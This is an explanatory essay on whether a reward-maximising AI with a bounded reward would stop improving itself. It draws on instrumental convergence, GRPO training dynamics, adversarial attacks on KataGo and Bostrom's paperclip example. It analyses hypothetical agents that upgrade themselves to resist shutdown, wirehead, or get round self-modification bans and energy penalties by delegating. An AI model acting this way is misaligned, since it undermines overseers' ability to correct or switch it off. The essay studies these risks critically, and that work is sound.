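# Would an AI system with a fixed reward stop improving itself?

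## The argument and what it assumes

Many AI systems are trained with a reward, a number that scores what they do, and some designs make that number the system's goal. One argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is that if the reward has a highest possible value, a very capable system would reach it and then have no reason to make itself more capable. The main reply goes back to computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both papers argue that survival, resources and greater ability help with almost any goal, and Bostrom's extends this to some goals that seem already achieved.

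In the mid-1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could then design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If a ceiling on reward stopped this process early, there would be much less to worry about.

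### Rewards, goals and self-improvement

In training, the system tries something, the scoring rule returns a number, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the system's internal settings so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. The trained system may have picked up habits or other goals that happened to score well, rather than the goal of getting reward. The argument concerns a system that does pursue reward, by predicting how much each course of action would bring and choosing the one that would bring the most.

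A reward is fixed if its scoring rule does not change while the system acts or learns, and bounded if it cannot exceed some finite maximum. The argument needs both properties, and a reward can be fixed without being bounded. For example, if a system gets one point for every chess game it wins, the rule never changes, but the total can grow for as long as there are games to play.

A utility function is more general than a reward and assigns a number to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent picks that option. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is called a maximiser. For a system that pursues reward in this way, utility is the reward it collects.

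Reward usually arrives over many steps. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this step's. The total that the agent tries to raise is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If no step can pay more than 1, this total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 the ceiling is 100. With γ at 0.5 it is only 2, because so impatient an agent gives almost no weight to anything more than a few steps ahead.

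A terminal goal, which Bostrom calls a "final" goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal, as a driver wants petrol to get somewhere.

Self-improvement can be defined narrowly or broadly. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that "gets better at getting better", which includes engineering a faster kind of memory but not buying more memory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the process as something that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can carry out together. The dispute about whether a system would stop needs a broad definition that covers any step by which a system makes itself, or a successor acting for it, more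 capable. Buying memory counts under this definition, as does building a second system to do the work, which Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), described as one way round a ban on self-modification.

### The argument in steps

The argument turns up mostly in informal discussion and has no standard text. Reconstructed, it runs:

1. The system acts only to raise its reward.
2. The reward is fixed, and it has a maximum that the system can reach.
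3. Once the system is at the maximum, no action raises its reward.
4. Improving itself is an action. So at the maximum the system has no reason to improve itself.

The nearest published statement of this argument is Menezes (2016), *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, which concludes that superintelligences designed by people, rather than evolved, would "become inert". In Menezes's version, the system rewrites its own utility function so that it always returns the highest value, a form of wireheading (getting reward by taking over the signal that reports it instead of doing the task). The four steps apply equally to a system that reaches its maximum by doing what its designers asked.

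Arithmetic supports step 3. On an exam marked out of a hundred, a student with 95 marks can gain at most five more, however long they revise. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents that improve themselves, bases its formal account of diminishing returns on this property of bounded scores, and includes the caveat that the strict limit disappears when the score has no upper bound. In some tasks, a system can clearly reach the maximum score. Researchers have solved checkers, and Yampolskiy points out that once a program has such a solution, its play cannot improve further. If a system's whole reward came from playing checkers perfectly, and nothing could ever interrupt the play, all four steps would hold.

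The argument depends heavily on the second of those conditions. The rules of checkers keep outside events from affecting the game, but a system running on a computer in a building that other people own has no such protection. Whether such a system is "at the maximum" depends on what that phrase means.

### Three meanings of "reaching the optimum"

The phrase can mean that training has stopped changing the system. This is a fact about the training algorithm, and it implies nothing about what the system would do if given the chance to improve itself by other means. Yampolskiy gives a non-AI example of a process that stops in this way, in which a program that rewrites other programs to run faster is applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20%, the second by 3%, and after a few more rounds the gain is zero. The program stops then because its method can find no further gains,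 though a better method might find more.

It can also mean that the system is receiving the highest reward it can get at the current step. The system may not still be receiving that reward next week.

It can also mean that the system's expected total reward over all future time cannot rise. Only this meaning makes step 3 true for a system that looks ahead, and it is a much stronger condition. The system would have to be certain of full reward at every later time step, or have no way to improve its chances.

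The optimum, in the usual technical sense, is the highest expected total reward a system can get, given what it can do. If it can improve itself, the best plan may include doing so. A system could be following that plan perfectly, and so be "at its optimum", while it was halfway through building a larger computer. Step 4 follows only if the system can reach the highest expected total without improving itself further.

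The informal argument is most persuasive when the listener thinks of the present reward, because it is easy to picture a meter at its highest mark. But the conclusion that the system would stop improving itself depends on a claim about its reward at all future times. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between present and future reward.

### The stopping condition

A more careful version drops the picture of a meter and compares two futures. A reward pursuer should make an improvement only if

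V₁ − V₀ > C + R

where V₁ is the expected total reward with the improvement (before counting its costs and risks), V₀ the expected total without it, C the reward that the system gives up in time and resources to make it, and R the expected loss from what might go wrong: the new version could break, or turn out to have different goals, or alarm the people in charge. The stopping condition holds once no available improvement passes this test.

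The left side follows the textbook measure of the value of information, which Bostrom explains in a footnote. This measure is the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus that of the best decisions made without it. In the textbook model, this value is never negative, and it is zero for information that will never change a decision. Likewise, a skill is worth nothing if it would never change what the system does or how well it succeeds, so any downside is a reason to do without it.

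An invented example illustrates the condition. An agent receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so its expected discounted total can be at most 100. At each step, someone may switch it off permanently, with probability p, which makes its expected total 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Each upgrade makes the agent better at avoiding shutdown and cuts p to a tenth of its previous value, but the upgrade's downsides and risks together amount to 5 units of reward.

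| Chance of shutdown per step | Expected total | Gain from the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50.3 | (starting point) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91.0 | 40.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9 | 0.9 |

The agent's reward starts at its maximum, but its expected total is about half of the ceiling. It makes the first two upgrades, which gain more than 5, and declines the third. So the argument is correct that a bounded reward can stop self-improvement. But the agent makes two upgrades even though its reward starts at the maximum, and by the time it stops, people are much less able to switch it off.

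The result depends on how patient the agent is. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of shutdown lowers the agent's expected reward by only about 0.02, so no upgrade is worth the reward it would use up. With γ at 0.999, the agent makes four upgrades before it stops. Heavy discounting therefore discourages investment that requires a large sacrifice. Bostrom notes that it need not end an expansion that was worthwhile to begin with, because it shrinks both the present value of far-future resources and the effort of acquiring them towards zero.

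A ceiling guarantees that the gains from successive upgrades eventually become small, but not that they become too small to justify the effort, because the effort required may be falling too. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that cares only about one small region of space, perhaps its home planet. It could still use outside resources to build stronger defences around the region and to calculate better ways of running it. Once it had self-reproducing probes, getting more resources would take very little effort, and Bostrom thinks the process "might well continue indefinitely" despite steeply declining returns.

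### Stopping, and stopping in time

The claim that an AI system would not improve itself forever is weaker than the claim that it would stop before becoming dangerous, and only the second would be reassuring. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, makes a related distinction between "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving". A recursively self-improving system could reach a limit and still end up far more capable than the people around it.

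Menezes accepts that a system has to be clever enough to defeat the protections on its utility function before it can become inert, and that the conventional dangers apply between human level and that point, which Menezes calls the protection limit. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI, makes a similar point from the opposing side. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* answers "Probably not", partly because a system that can be satisfied may still be hard to satisfy. A system that would be satisfied with a single solar system would still start by using up the Earth.

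A system with a reason to improve itself might still be unable to. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find as research advances, which would slow a self-improving system whatever its goals.

### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro's paper lists "drives", which he defines as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". On this account, sufficiently advanced systems will tend to model their own workings and improve themselves, make their goals explicit as utility functions, and act more and more like the rational agents of economic theory. They will protect those utility functions from modification, and the instruments that measure their success from corruption. They will also protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

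Self-improvement is on the list because a change to a system's own software or hardware affects everything it does afterwards. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient gets, as Omohundro put it in the talk, "better performance forever". Omohundro (2013) adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* that an efficiency gain takes resources to discover and install only once but benefits the system for the rest of its life, so the system gains more by making it sooner. His example is a chess robot built to win as many games as possible against good players. It would seek better search algorithms, more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.

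The example has no ceiling, though, because there is always another game to win. A system already performing at its maximum gains nothing from "better performance forever", so this part of Omohundro's case doesn't affect the argument. His point about self-protection still applies. A system with a bounded reward stops collecting it when unplugged, just as an unplugged robot stops winning games. If greater ability makes unplugging less likely, the system has a reason to want that ability, as in the table above.

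Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is more guarded. It holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals
- cognitive enhancement, meaning better reasoning and more knowledge
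- technological perfection
- resource acquisition

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims in life fill out tax returns without having a drive to do so. Later researchers turned part of the thesis into formal theorems about power, which are better discussed with the question of shutdown.

Cognitive enhancement is the item on Bostrom's list closest to self-improvement, and he allows many exceptions to it. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. Gaining intelligence and knowledge takes time, effort, storage and processing, which the agent may prefer to save. Its final goals may involve not knowing certain things. If other agents can observe it, it may be better off knowing less because of commitments, signalling or those agents' preferences. Some flaws are also harmless in practice. An agent whose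 probabilities do not add up can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that never expects to meet such a bookmaker gains little by fixing them.

Bostrom uses the sea squirt to illustrate the point about the resources that intelligence requires. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. This is one of the closest natural parallels to the stopping argument. The larva can do without that part of its brain because it has very little left to decide, whereas a system that people might switch off or rivals might overtake still has decisions to make.

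At the other extreme, Bostrom says that a rational agent would place a "very high" value on cognitive enhancement if its final goals were fairly unbounded and it were in a position to become the first superintelligence, able to shape the future as it liked. He makes this claim for "at least" this special case, which doesn't include an agent with a bounded reward. For bounded goals, the paper makes the weaker claim that enhancement tends to help, along with the argument about easily acquired resources and ever stronger defences. That argument assumes a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious opposition. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may often find expansion not worthwhile, and that competition between similarly powerful agents could also rule it out, so a weaker system might stop where a stronger one would continue.

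Some goals give a system little reason to grow. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* says that utility maximisation seems to lead quickly to an interest in controlling everything, except when the utility function is easily satiable or concerned only with the near future. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that one insatiable goal in a mixture makes the whole mixture insatiable, just as a person who has all the oxygen they need may still want to go on improving the world. This is a good reason to doubt that a system with many tangled goals would ever be satisfied. The argument is weaker for a system with a single bounded reward, where the case for continued self-improvement has to rest on uncertainty and defence instead.

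### A concession about reward maximisers

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) supports part of the argument's conclusion, although it was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much to spread the worry about self-improving AI. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm set aside the reinforcement learning agents of the day, "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". They wrote that such an agent might wirehead and "may not be able to become superintelligent". They were worried about future systems with a utility function over states of the world.

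Their reason differs from the one in the four steps. They explained that an agent of this kind does not model itself, so it cannot protect or improve its own hardware. This claim is about what the agent can do, and it would hold even if the reward had no maximum. It also depends on the reinforcement learners of 2012 having no representation of themselves as programs running on machines. A reward maximiser with such a representation could work out that its future reward depended on its machine staying switched on.

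## Training runs that reach their ceiling

The stopping argument is strongest for training itself, because the thing that stops is an algorithm and nobody has to guess what the system wants. Noughts and crosses is a small example. The game has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, so a program can keep a table with one entry for each. An entry is 1 if noughts will win from there, −1 if crosses will win, and 0 for a draw. At the start, only the entries for finished games are reliable, and all the others are 0. The program then sweeps through the table repeatedly, each time giving every unfinished position the value of the best move for the side to play.

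After one sweep the table is correct for every position with one move left, after two sweeps for every position with two moves left, and so on. No game lasts more than nine moves, so after nine sweeps the whole table is correct. The entry for the empty board is 0, since perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The program now plays as well as any player can, and further sweeps change nothing.

Mathematicians have proved similar results for much larger problems, but the proofs usually assume, among other things, that the learner tries every action in every situation. A language model can't do that for every possible conversation, so it has to be trained on a sample of them.

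### How the signal runs out

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that started much of the recent work on training language models to reason, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say a maths problem.
2. An automatic checker gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
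3. The algorithm converts each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the others in its group.
4. The algorithm changes the model's internal settings so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A cap limits how much one update can change.

The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

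where rᵢ is the answer's own reward, the standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a group of eight answers, the formula gives:

| Right answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
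| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

When seven of the eight answers are right, training strongly lowers the probability of the wrong answer and slightly raises the probability of each right one. When all eight are right, every reward is at its maximum and equal to the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then stops learning from that question, as the argument implies.

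But the top row of the table is also all zeros. A model that gets every answer to a question wrong stops learning from it too, even though its reward is at the minimum. This happens whenever the sampled answers all score the same, whether the score is high or low. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, so learning concentrates on questions the model gets right only some of the time.

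The signal also fades well before the model is perfect. If the model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, all eight answers will be right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and those groups provide no signal. At 99% accuracy, 92% of groups provide none. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how, as the model improves during training, a growing share of questions yields the maximum reward for every answer, which leaves fewer useful questions in each batch and makes the updates noisier.

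Engineers treat this as a fault and have found many ways around it, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several of them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards the groups in which every answer scored the same and replaces them with groups from new questions. RL-ZVP gets a signal from these groups by using how uncertain the model was about each word. The zero in the table therefore results from applying one formula to one set of questions, and developers can change either.

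### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) to study whole training runs, each with thousands of questions. In most experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on maths problems whose answers a program could check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each of these problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average pass rate.

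They fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)ᴮ)

Here R is the pass rate after an amount of computing C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cₘ is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In the largest run, B was 1.7. With that value, the model has made 76% of its total gain at twice Cₘ and 98% at ten times Cₘ. Doubling the computing from ten to twenty times Cₘ adds little more than 1% of the total gain.

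That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out a short stretch at the start, and it predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The actual pass rate levelled off near 65%. This is good evidence that the ceiling is real, because the prediction could easily have failed. A power law, another standard curve, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% when fitted to the same data.

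The levelling-off supports the claim that training stops, but not that it stops at the maximum reward. The pass rate was heading for about 0.65 out of a possible 1, so roughly a third of the model's attempts at the set-aside problems would still fail however long the run continued. The algorithm had run out of improvements it could find, much like Yampolskiy's program that rewrites other programs to run faster.

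The ceiling also moved when the researchers changed the method. Doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling of an early version from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the error margin of about 0.02. Longer answers, bigger batches and permanently dropping questions the model already got right at least 90% of the time also raised it. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the training compute. Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. After Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings, undoing any one of them made little difference to the final level, so the effects do not simply add up.

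In many runs it is hard to know whether a ceiling is near. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the flat part of the curve typically appears only late, far beyond the computing budget of most training runs. Before then, a simpler law with no ceiling, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fits about as well. That law must eventually fail for a pass rate, which can't go above 1, but a developer may not be able to tell when from the early part of a run.

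### Go programs that were superhuman and beatable

A pass rate of 0.65 shows that a system is still short of perfect, but some training scores can't show this. The strongest Go programs, for example, learn mostly by playing against themselves. A program wins about half its games against a copy of itself however strong it is, so its self-play results can't show how far it is from perfect.

KataGo is a Go program of this kind, far stronger than any human professional in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat it. The attacker learned to draw KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. This strategy worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to use it without a computer's help and convincingly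 beat various superhuman programs.

The likely explanation is that such rings seldom arise in self-play. Neither copy of the program has learned to set the trap, so neither loses games by walking into it, and training doesn't correct the weakness. In Go the program practises only the positions that its own style of play leads to, whereas in noughts and crosses it checks every position, including the absurd ones.

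KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. After some further training, the old attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developers then added positions from the new attacks. Another retrained attacker, which used a larger, more oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The win rate was lower than in the original attack, so the defence had helped somewhat. But a perfect player who took each colour equally often would lose at most half its games to anyone, and humans find these positions easy to handle.

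KataGo's play fell far enough short of optimal that a human player could exploit the gap, which years of training had not revealed. A system that really pursued wins and knew about the attack would have had a good reason to improve itself.

### What the trained system wants

KataGo has no information about the attack and, as far as anyone can tell, has no goals outside the game. Training curves show only that an algorithm has stopped changing a system. The argument is about a system that pursues reward, and training on reward may not produce one.

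In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that a system trained with reward usually won't come to want reward. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. In these methods, reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and over many updates this shapes how the system makes decisions. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot is earning this reward, its processing is mostly about rubbish and bins, so training builds up ways of deciding that lead to rubbish being put away. The robot may later learn that the button triggers the updates, but it still has no particular reason to want the button pressed, because its training has never rewarded decisions made for that purpose.

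Turner rejects the argument that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. By the same reasoning, people should want the greatest possible number of copies of their DNA, since evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people mostly want food, friends and children. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

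Turner also writes that if the theorems guaranteeing perfect learning applied to people, a learning algorithm could force someone to become a drug addict, because it would have to try the drug, discover the high reward and then seek it out from across the world. Real learners don't try everything, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself. So although the guarantee works for noughts and crosses, it is little help in predicting what a general-purpose system would end up wanting.

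The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to do the task, so training will tend to select the first policy. The two policies would score the same only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which Christiano called "an extremely strong condition". Steve Byrnes, another researcher, took a position in between. He would have softened the claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily", and pointed out that other features of the training algorithm can favour one policy even when another earns slightly more.

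The disagreement is largely about how often the reward differs from success at the task during training. For example, a checker might have a bug that passes any answer ending in a particular phrase. Under GRPO, wrong answers in a group that end with the phrase get the same advantage as correct ones, so training makes similar answers more likely. If no answer uses the phrase, a model whose goal is to get the mathematics right and a model whose goal is to get high marks write the same answers and receive identical updates. Real checkers have many bugs, which supports Christiano's case. But training can't reward a model for using a bug until the model happens to find one, and this supports Turner's case.

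Turner conceded that he expected intelligent systems to have weaker, secondary values around reward, and that he had not worked out what changes when training starts from a language model that already knows a lot about the world. Today's systems start that way, and such a model may have read about rewards and graders before receiving any reward. It is safest to read his conclusion as a claim about what training does not guarantee.

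Even in that weaker form, it matters for the stopping argument. Suppose the rubbish robot's reward is capped at 1 per day, for a clean office. If the robot has learned the goal of clearing away rubbish wherever there is any, that goal has no cap, and the cap on its reward doesn't limit how much ability it could use. Reaching the cap would only mean that training had stopped correcting the goal. If Christiano is right and the robot does pursue reward, the cap matters again, but so does the risk that somebody will switch the robot off tomorrow.

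Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, come to a related conclusion by a route that needs no theory of what goes on inside the system. They give the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the belief that training yields a model which really does satisfy the objective its developers specified. They then divide the gap between the trained model and the ideal one into three parts, none of which can be negative:

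- Approximation error: no possible setting of this particular network matches the ideal behaviour.
- Estimation error: the training data are a finite sample and differ from what the model will meet in use.
- Optimization error: the algorithm fails to find the best settings, even for the data it has.

The assumption is true only if all three are exactly zero, and in practice none of them is. The argument is correct, but by itself it shows only that a trained model falls short of its objective. It doesn't show that the model lacks that objective as a goal, since a club chess player also falls short of perfect play and still wants to win.

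Estimation error is the part that is relevant to goals, because a finite set of examples fits many different rules. Maier and colleagues mention an image model that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. It associated leaves with insects, and could fail when an insect was against another background. Its score on the training photographs would not have revealed this flaw. KataGo's trouble with rings looks like the same kind of error.

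They add that the objective is only a proxy for what the developers intended, and that optimizing hard for a proxy can eventually make the real result worse, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Since nobody can work out in advance when the result will start to get worse, they recommend deliberately limiting optimization, for example by ending training early. Relying on a ceiling is nearly the reverse, because a system that trains until it can score no higher has already gone past any such limit.

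### Developers move the target

A ceiling also lasts only until people change the target. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers widely used to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To outside observers, models seemed to be approaching the limit of their ability.

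Much of the limit came from flaws in the test. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. If all of them had been impossible, an honest solver could not have scored above about 84%. OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training. Every model it probed, including two from rival companies, could reproduce details of certain problems or their official solutions from memory.

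OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that test too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. These benchmarks are used to test models rather than train them, but developers also change training rewards. When Khatri and colleagues dropped the questions that their model had mastered, they changed what it was rewarded for in the middle of a run. Some systems use benchmark scores directly to improve themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, draws on them to choose which versions to develop further.

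A training run can have a fixed, bounded reward even though the larger process of building AI does not. When a model reaches its ceiling, it stops improving, and its developers write harder questions or start again with a bigger network, whose goals may differ from the old one's. Under the broad definition, this process counts as self-improvement once AI systems do a meaningful part of the work.

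AI agents already help with AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These are success rates on particular kinds of task, not shares of all OpenAI's research. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that monitors a training run doesn't need to want a more capable successor, because the people who gave it the job already do.

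## A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips

If developers choose the target, they could try giving a machine a task that ends. In Bostrom's best-known example of a dangerous goal, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the Earth to make them. An obvious fix is to tell it to make exactly one million. A small factory can make that many, and afterwards the machine would seem to have no use for more steel, computers or intelligence.

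Bostrom replies that the machine could never be certain it had finished. He first made the point in a footnote about an order for 32 paperclips. After building them, the machine could use spare resources to check the count and that each one met the specification, again and again. He limited the argument to cases where the extra work has no relevant downside for the machine and no other action has a higher expected utility. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the argument for a million paperclips. The argument's strength depends on how often those conditions hold.

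### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million good paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has made and counted them, and it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million, so its expected utility is 0.999999. A far bigger computer and better instruments would let it find and correct nearly every remaining mistake, which would cut the chance of a mistake to one in a billion. Expected utility would rise to 0.999999999, a gain of just under one in a million.

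A maximiser pursues any gain, even one most people would dismiss as nothing. If it has no other goal, it builds the computer, even if that takes all the steel in a country.

The doubt never runs out because of the way evidence works. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, a check changes the odds of failure like this:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if the batch is wrong / chance of this result if the batch is right)

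If a wrong batch would pass the check one time in a thousand and a right batch always passes, each pass divides the odds that the batch is wrong by 1,000. The odds never reach zero, however many times the batch passes. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher quotes the book's key passage, according to which a sensible Bayesian agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed.

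Checking the paperclips again helps only if it might reveal a mistake that the machine could then fix. The machine's utility depends on the number of paperclips, not on its confidence in that number, so recounting a correct batch doesn't increase it.

An order for exactly a million paperclips, rather than at least a million, also gives the machine more reason to build inspection instruments. Suppose each paperclip has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty. Then a batch of a million has only a 37% chance of containing no faulty ones. If the order were for *at least* a million, ten spares, which are easy to make, would cut the chance of falling short to about one in a hundred million. If the order is for exactly a million, the machine can't add spares, because even one extra good paperclip would make the count wrong, so it has to rely on inspection instead.

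Now add the risk that a bigger project alarms people, who come and destroy the paperclips. Each round of checking is worth making only if it adds less risk than it removes:

| Chance of failure before the check | Chance of failure after it | Largest added risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1 million |
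| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 1 billion |

If each round of checking carries a one-in-100,000 chance of provoking such a raid, the machine checks once and stops. Seizing a country's steel would surely be riskier than that for any machine people could still defeat, so Bostrom's argument works best for a machine that nobody could defeat.

This deterrent works only if the order requires the paperclips to go on existing. If the machine just has to *have made* a million, a raid after the work is finished can't undo a success. It can only keep the machine from correcting a mistake, which would also have gone uncorrected if the machine had stopped. Even a 99% chance of being shut down partway through would then be no reason to skip the check.

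### What another check could find

Some of the doubts in Bostrom's book are about the machine's own mind, such as whether it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them. These doubts are the hardest to remove, and it is not obvious that more checking would reduce them.

Suppose the machine's one-in-a-million doubt combines a 999-in-a-billion chance that it has miscounted with a 1-in-a-billion chance that its camera shows paperclips that aren't there. A recount fails to catch a miscount one time in a thousand. When the first recount comes out right, the total doubt falls to about 2 in a billion, and after the second it is barely above 1 in a billion. Further recounts hardly reduce the doubt, because a camera with this fault would show a million paperclips every time.

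A second camera of a different design could reduce the doubt further. The next possible source of error would be whatever the two cameras share, such as the memory that stores their results. If the memory falsified everything stored in it, every test would come out the same way, and a test that can come out only one way has no value.

So recounting by the same method soon stops being useful, and the machine needs an independent method. This makes the machine less likely to count forever but more likely to improve itself, since new sensors, separate memory and a second system to inspect the first would all make it more capable.

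False alarms push the machine in the same direction. Suppose the counter wrongly reports a missing paperclip once in every thousand counts of a correct batch, while the real chance of a missing paperclip is one in a million. A report of a missing paperclip is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. Adding a paperclip would almost certainly spoil a correct batch, so the machine should ignore the report, which makes a single count useless. If the counter's errors are independent, the chance that a paperclip really is missing rises to about 50% after two such reports in a row and 99.9% after three. With odds like these, the machine needs either several independent counts or a much better counter.

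The machine could not be certain that no further test would help, by the same rule that kept it from being certain about the paperclips. There might always be a useful test that it hadn't thought of. But the value of looking for one is the product of three small probabilities: that something is wrong, that an undiscovered test would reveal it, and that the machine could then fix it. If each is one in a million, the product is 10⁻¹⁸. The argument shows that this number is above zero, but gives no reason to think it is bigger than anything else the machine might care about.

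### What would count as a cost

To a machine that cares only about paperclips, a huge electricity bill that somebody else pays isn't a cost. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) makes the general point: "A cost is something you don't want." He is answering people who assume that a superintelligence could get resources and better thinking at little cost, which he says already assumes something about what it wants. The same objection applies to anyone who assumes that running costs would stop the checking. They would if the designers had included them in the goal, or if the machine needed the resources for something else.

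A second goal could give the machine a reason to stop recounting its paperclips. A machine that also schedules operations for a hospital, for example, would lose more by taking computers away from patients than it could gain from another recount. But if the second goal is also finite, then once both jobs look finished, the machine has two results to keep checking and no better use for its resources. If the second goal has no limit, the machine stops checking paperclips because it can put the world's resources toward that goal instead, which makes people no safer.

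The designers could instead subtract a small amount of utility for every unit of energy the machine uses. If the penalty were one billionth per kilowatt-hour, the machine would use at most 999 kilowatt-hours on the check that gains almost one in a million, and less than one kilowatt-hour on the next, which gains almost one in a billion. This ends the checking without requiring the machine to be clever. The penalty would have to cover energy used by any other machine that this one builds or hires, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by delegating the checking.

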